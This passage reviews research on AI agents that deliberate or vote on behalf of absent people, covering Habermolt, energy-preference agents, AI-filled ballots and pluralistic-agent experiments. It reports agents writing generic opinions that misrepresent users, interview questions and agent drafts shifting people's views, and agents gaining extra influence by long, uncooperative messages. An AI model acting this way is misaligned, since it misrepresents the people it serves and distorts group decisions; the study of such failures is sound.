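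Jarrett and colleagues propose extending the agents to write the opinion as well, which would make the comparison much closer. An agent would then have to infer a person's view on a new question from their views on other questions, as the survey twins did when they drifted towards typical answers. In a group discussion, this drift would most affect people with unusual views, whose opinions the mediator would never receive.

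Agents that write only critiques are also worth testing for a tendency towards generic answers, and the existing data would be enough. A researcher could give each agent the opinions and critiques of another member of the same group, while keeping the question and the draft the same. If the new critiques suited the original person just as well, the agent would have learned to write critiques without learning to represent anyone in particular.

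## Letting agents speak for people in real deliberations

A bad critique from a stand-in gives a researcher a misleading result in a simulation, but when the agent acts for a real person, a group may count that person as supporting something they oppose. Using agents this way therefore requires finding out what the person thinks, getting their authorisation, and noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes. The DeepMind team had to do little of this because participants typed their own opinions and no decision depended on the agents' critiques.

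*Habermolt* describes a public website where agents deliberate on behalf of real users, who are absent but can inspect and correct their agents. The paper calls this AI-delegated deliberation. In May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Its builders regard the digital representatives study as the closest earlier work, but they object that people cannot see or correct what a model writes for them in simulations of this kind.

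A Habermolt agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a memory that carries over between deliberations. It checks the open deliberations at intervals the user sets, joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion. It can read everyone else's opinions and propose a group statement if it finds an important position missing. Every agent then ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares them in pairs, picks the winner. There is no critique stage. A user who disagrees with what the agent wrote can edit it, and the site recounts the votes. Users therefore delegate the opinion, the ranking and the choice of deliberations to join, whereas participants in the DeepMind study delegated only a critique.

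### Eliciting the view

Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic. The builders compared opinions written with and without this interview, using a score for how alike two texts are (higher means more alike):

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity within a deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 766 | 0.745 |
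| Submitted by an agent hosted elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar, so the similarity is unlikely to come from the style of a single model.

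Similarity is an imperfect sign of misrepresentation, however. People who join the same deliberation may really agree, so accurate opinions would also be alike. Agents may also express different views in the same stock phrases. Even a varied set of opinions can misrepresent every user. There are only 33 interview opinions, and they come from users who cared enough about a topic to complete an interview, so their views may have been more distinctive to begin with. A better test would ask users to write an opinion before they see the one their agent wrote from memory, and then compare the two.

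An agent's interview questions can influence the opinions it is meant to represent. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a parent whose agent asks about a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Low and Duys, who built Habermolt, acknowledge that the agent also decides what to write down and how to interpret a vague answer.

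Asking users whether they feel well represented doesn't solve the problem. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help design agents to express their preferences about household energy. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey. The participants corrected it in an interview, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and revised the description where the answers differed too much. Ten of the 12 then strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

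The participants and the agents also separately answered a new set of scenarios, and the match ranged from full agreement to almost none. The agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. The interviews had not covered car charging. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the grid.

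Twelve people are too few to show how common such errors are, but the study shows why users might miss them. Each participant saw only their own agent, mostly on questions where they had already corrected it, so nobody could notice that the agents all leaned the same way. Some participants also moved towards their agent's answer. One had opposed automated control of appliances but decided, after reading the agent's version, that their real objection was to control by a third party. The agent may have helped the participant clarify their view or persuaded them to change it slightly, and their approval afterwards doesn't show which. Anyone checking an agent should therefore collect the person's answer before showing them the agent's, on questions that the interview did not cover.

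### Authorising the agent

At the start of their interviews, all of Fell's participants preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Most were willing to give general consent for researchers, companies or government to use their agents later, provided they were told about each use and could opt out. Habermolt relies on general consent, since users set a schedule and the agent picks the deliberations. Low and Duys concede that an agent can predict a person's wishes correctly and still have no mandate to act on them.

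The question of a mandate is hardest when the person has done nothing, as with voters who stay at home. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested whether AI ballots could make up for their absence. The journal version (2026) covers more than 50,000 simulated voters. Much of the data comes from a 2023 vote on public budget projects in the Swiss city of Aarau. The researchers removed the ballots of real voters whose survey answers suggested low engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, and had language models fill in new ones based on the surveys.

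Average agreement between a person's individual choices and the model's was only 5.68% in the Aarau vote and 28% in an earlier trial vote held by survey, compared with 84.5% in US national elections, which had only two options. The winning projects matched much better, at about 70% on average under two proportional voting rules. One of these, equal shares, splits the budget equally among the voters, and each voter's share can pay only for projects that voter supported. In one test under this rule, AI ballots for 94 of 126 low-engagement voters recovered up to 50% more of the agreement lost through abstention than AI ballots for randomly chosen voters.

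The voting rule accounts for part of the good match. Equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects that need little support, and 84% of the winners stayed the same even when 80% of voters were missing. Under such a rule, the winners will change little even if many ballots are wrong, just as any digital representative will look faithful if critiques don't affect the mediator's output. Agreement on the winners is therefore weak evidence that the models accurately predicted what the absent voters wanted.

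Majumdar and colleagues do not advocate replacing voters, and they exclude people who abstain on purpose. But a deliberate abstainer looks the same as someone who meant to vote and didn't, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask. The people in the Aarau data had voted and completed surveys. Someone who does neither provides little information for a model to use and has given no sign of wanting a representative.

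### Correcting the agent

Habermolt users can edit an opinion, tell the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. Each week, the site emails them the recent action by their agent that another language model rated most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one.

The low number of revisions could mean that the agents were usually right, or that hardly anyone checked. The builders interpret it as a failure of the correction process, and Low and Duys suggest that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome doesn't affect them. If so, people might revise more often in a deliberation with real consequences, but there is no evidence of this yet. A platform could learn more by recording whether users opened an opinion before leaving it unchanged, and by asking a random sample of users to rate an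 opinion.

A user's correction only partly solves the problem. The agent usually updates its memory, which affects its future opinions, but its earlier contributions to similar deliberations stay the same. The user would have to find and fix each one, which takes more work the more the agent has contributed. The site also has no way to distinguish a user correcting a mistake from one who has changed their mind. The builders propose asking the user, since only a mistake casts doubt on what the agent wrote before.

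Corrections can also overshoot. One of Fell's participants opposed a cheaper energy tariff for struggling households, but the agent supported it until the description explicitly included that opposition. The agent later opposed another proposal involving such a tariff, on which the participant was neutral. A builder should therefore test each correction on related questions as well as the one that prompted it.

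### Taking part or sending an agent

The largest test with real people is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. In the study, 746 people in the US went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI policy question. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data.

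- **Direct discussion.** The person discussed the budget in a group with four AI agents.
- **Pluralistic agents.** An agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a group of agents.
- **Single AI.** One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, also taking into account four interviews with simulated people.

In the first two processes, a separate model drafted the group's budget and revised it as the discussion went on. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave direct discussion 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues also report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion in satisfaction, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. A figure of 68% therefore doesn't mean that 68% of people were satisfied, and it depends on the measure:

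| Measure | Pluralistic agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Final comparison, 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The differences are in standard deviations. The last two percentages are derived from them, and the 68% matches only the satisfaction questionnaire. On fairness, the difference between speaking in person and sending an agent was not statistically significant.

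The direct participants talked only with AI agents playing invented people, so the study doesn't show how sending an agent compares with a meeting of citizens. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, which may have made direct discussion less attractive. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly between joining it themselves and sending an agent.

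Most participants thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and differences in this judgment explained almost none of the satisfaction gap. People seem to care about something other than accuracy. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

Feeling steamrolled may be a reasonable response to how the agents behave. In 5,947 deliberations among agents for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the instructions each person gave their agent. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one its person wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. Telling them to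 argue more analytically made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, which used only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the group brought the budget 6.2 percentage points closer to what its person wanted, compared with the budgets of groups the agent did not join. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points. Going from 5 words per message to 100 would therefore add about 3.4 points, more than half of the gain from having an agent in the group.

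An agent that gives its person more influence than they would have had themselves fails the standard of outcome equivalence, but the person may well prefer it. Participants with less cooperative agents liked pluralistic agents more, relative to direct discussion. If everyone asked for a stubborn, long-winded agent, the advantage would shrink and the discussion would get worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested this.

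### Objections and replies

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) cite the digital representatives study in arguing against agents that stand in for citizens. They ask whether such agents would serve democracy even if they predicted people's views well. They accept that elected politicians often represent voters poorly and that agents might do better, but still think the idea is bad on first principles.

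Lazar and Manuali object that such systems treat preferences as fixed, extrapolating from what people said at the start without letting them update their views. They think a process with several rounds could solve this. Habermolt's revision is one such solution, although few people use it. The objection only partly fits the DeepMind design, because participants wrote a new opinion on every question. The agent takes over the person's reaction to the draft, which is their first contact with what the rest of the group thinks, since participants never see each other's opinions.

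More fundamentally, people who send an agent cannot change their minds by engaging with those who disagree with them. Lazar and Manuali value such engagement both because it produces better-considered views and for its own sake. Anthis and colleagues' findings partly answer this objection, because people's own views did change when an agent spoke for them. Participants divided the budget before and after each process, and the average change was 13.9 percentage points with pluralistic agents and 15.4 with direct discussion.

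These figures cannot show that an opposing argument changed people's minds. Views also shifted in the single-AI process, which had no discussion, so an interview or the final budget may be enough to change people's views. Some of the change may be noise, since people who divide a budget twice rarely give the same numbers, and the study had no group that simply answered again. A larger shift also doesn't mean that the new view was better considered. Participants rated the process while it was under way, whereas a user who is absent from a real deliberation may never read it.

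*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that agents respond to each other as people do, which casts doubt on whether they could reconsider opinions on people's behalf. The study used six recent models to simulate discussions between agents based on profiles of Korean citizens. In the main model's discussions, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides. But when the same agents spoke without seeing anyone else's contributions, the groups ended in nearly the same place in five of the six models. Reminding agents of their starting position sharply reduced the changes. A representative that is given its user's opinion may therefore stick to it, which keeps it faithful to the user but leaves little room for persuasion.

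Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 poll in which South Koreans spent three days deliberating about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing them barely changed, going from 59.3% to 59.2%. But with all six models, the simulated groups ended with a majority against finishing them. The agents were given only five facts about each person, so agents that had interviewed their users might do better.

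Delegation also removes the civic value of taking part. Lazar and Manuali argue that nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. Low and Duys accept that the skills of arguing things through could decay, but they reply that agents are for discussions people would otherwise miss, such as a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase. Someone who would never have attended loses no practice by sending an agent. This holds only if agents don't also replace people who would have attended, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

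Lazar and Manuali also doubt that agents would preserve the diversity of judgment that helps groups decide well. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent. Agents built on the same model are likely to share errors. In the Korean study, two agents with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. When Anthis and colleagues had agents for simulated people write rules for groups of AI agents, 916 of 1,000 sets of rules required human approval for some actions, and the discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Topic interviews may help, but this objection has the weakest reply so far.

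Finally, the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali point out that everyone can understand a majority vote, whereas nobody can inspect how a language model reaches a verdict. This objection applies fully to a mediator that writes the outcome, but less to agents that only vote, because anyone can check a count under the Schulze method or equal shares. But the losers cannot check whether the other side's agents voted as their users would have. The high fairness ratings do not show that losers would accept a real decision, since participants in that study had nothing at stake.

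One way to limit the problem is to treat the agents' output as a proposal and leave the final vote to people. Tessler and colleagues similarly recommend, in their 2026 paper on AI mediation, that people be free to revise or reject a mediator's statements. They also suggest showing participants their predicted rankings of the statements so that they can correct them before the count.
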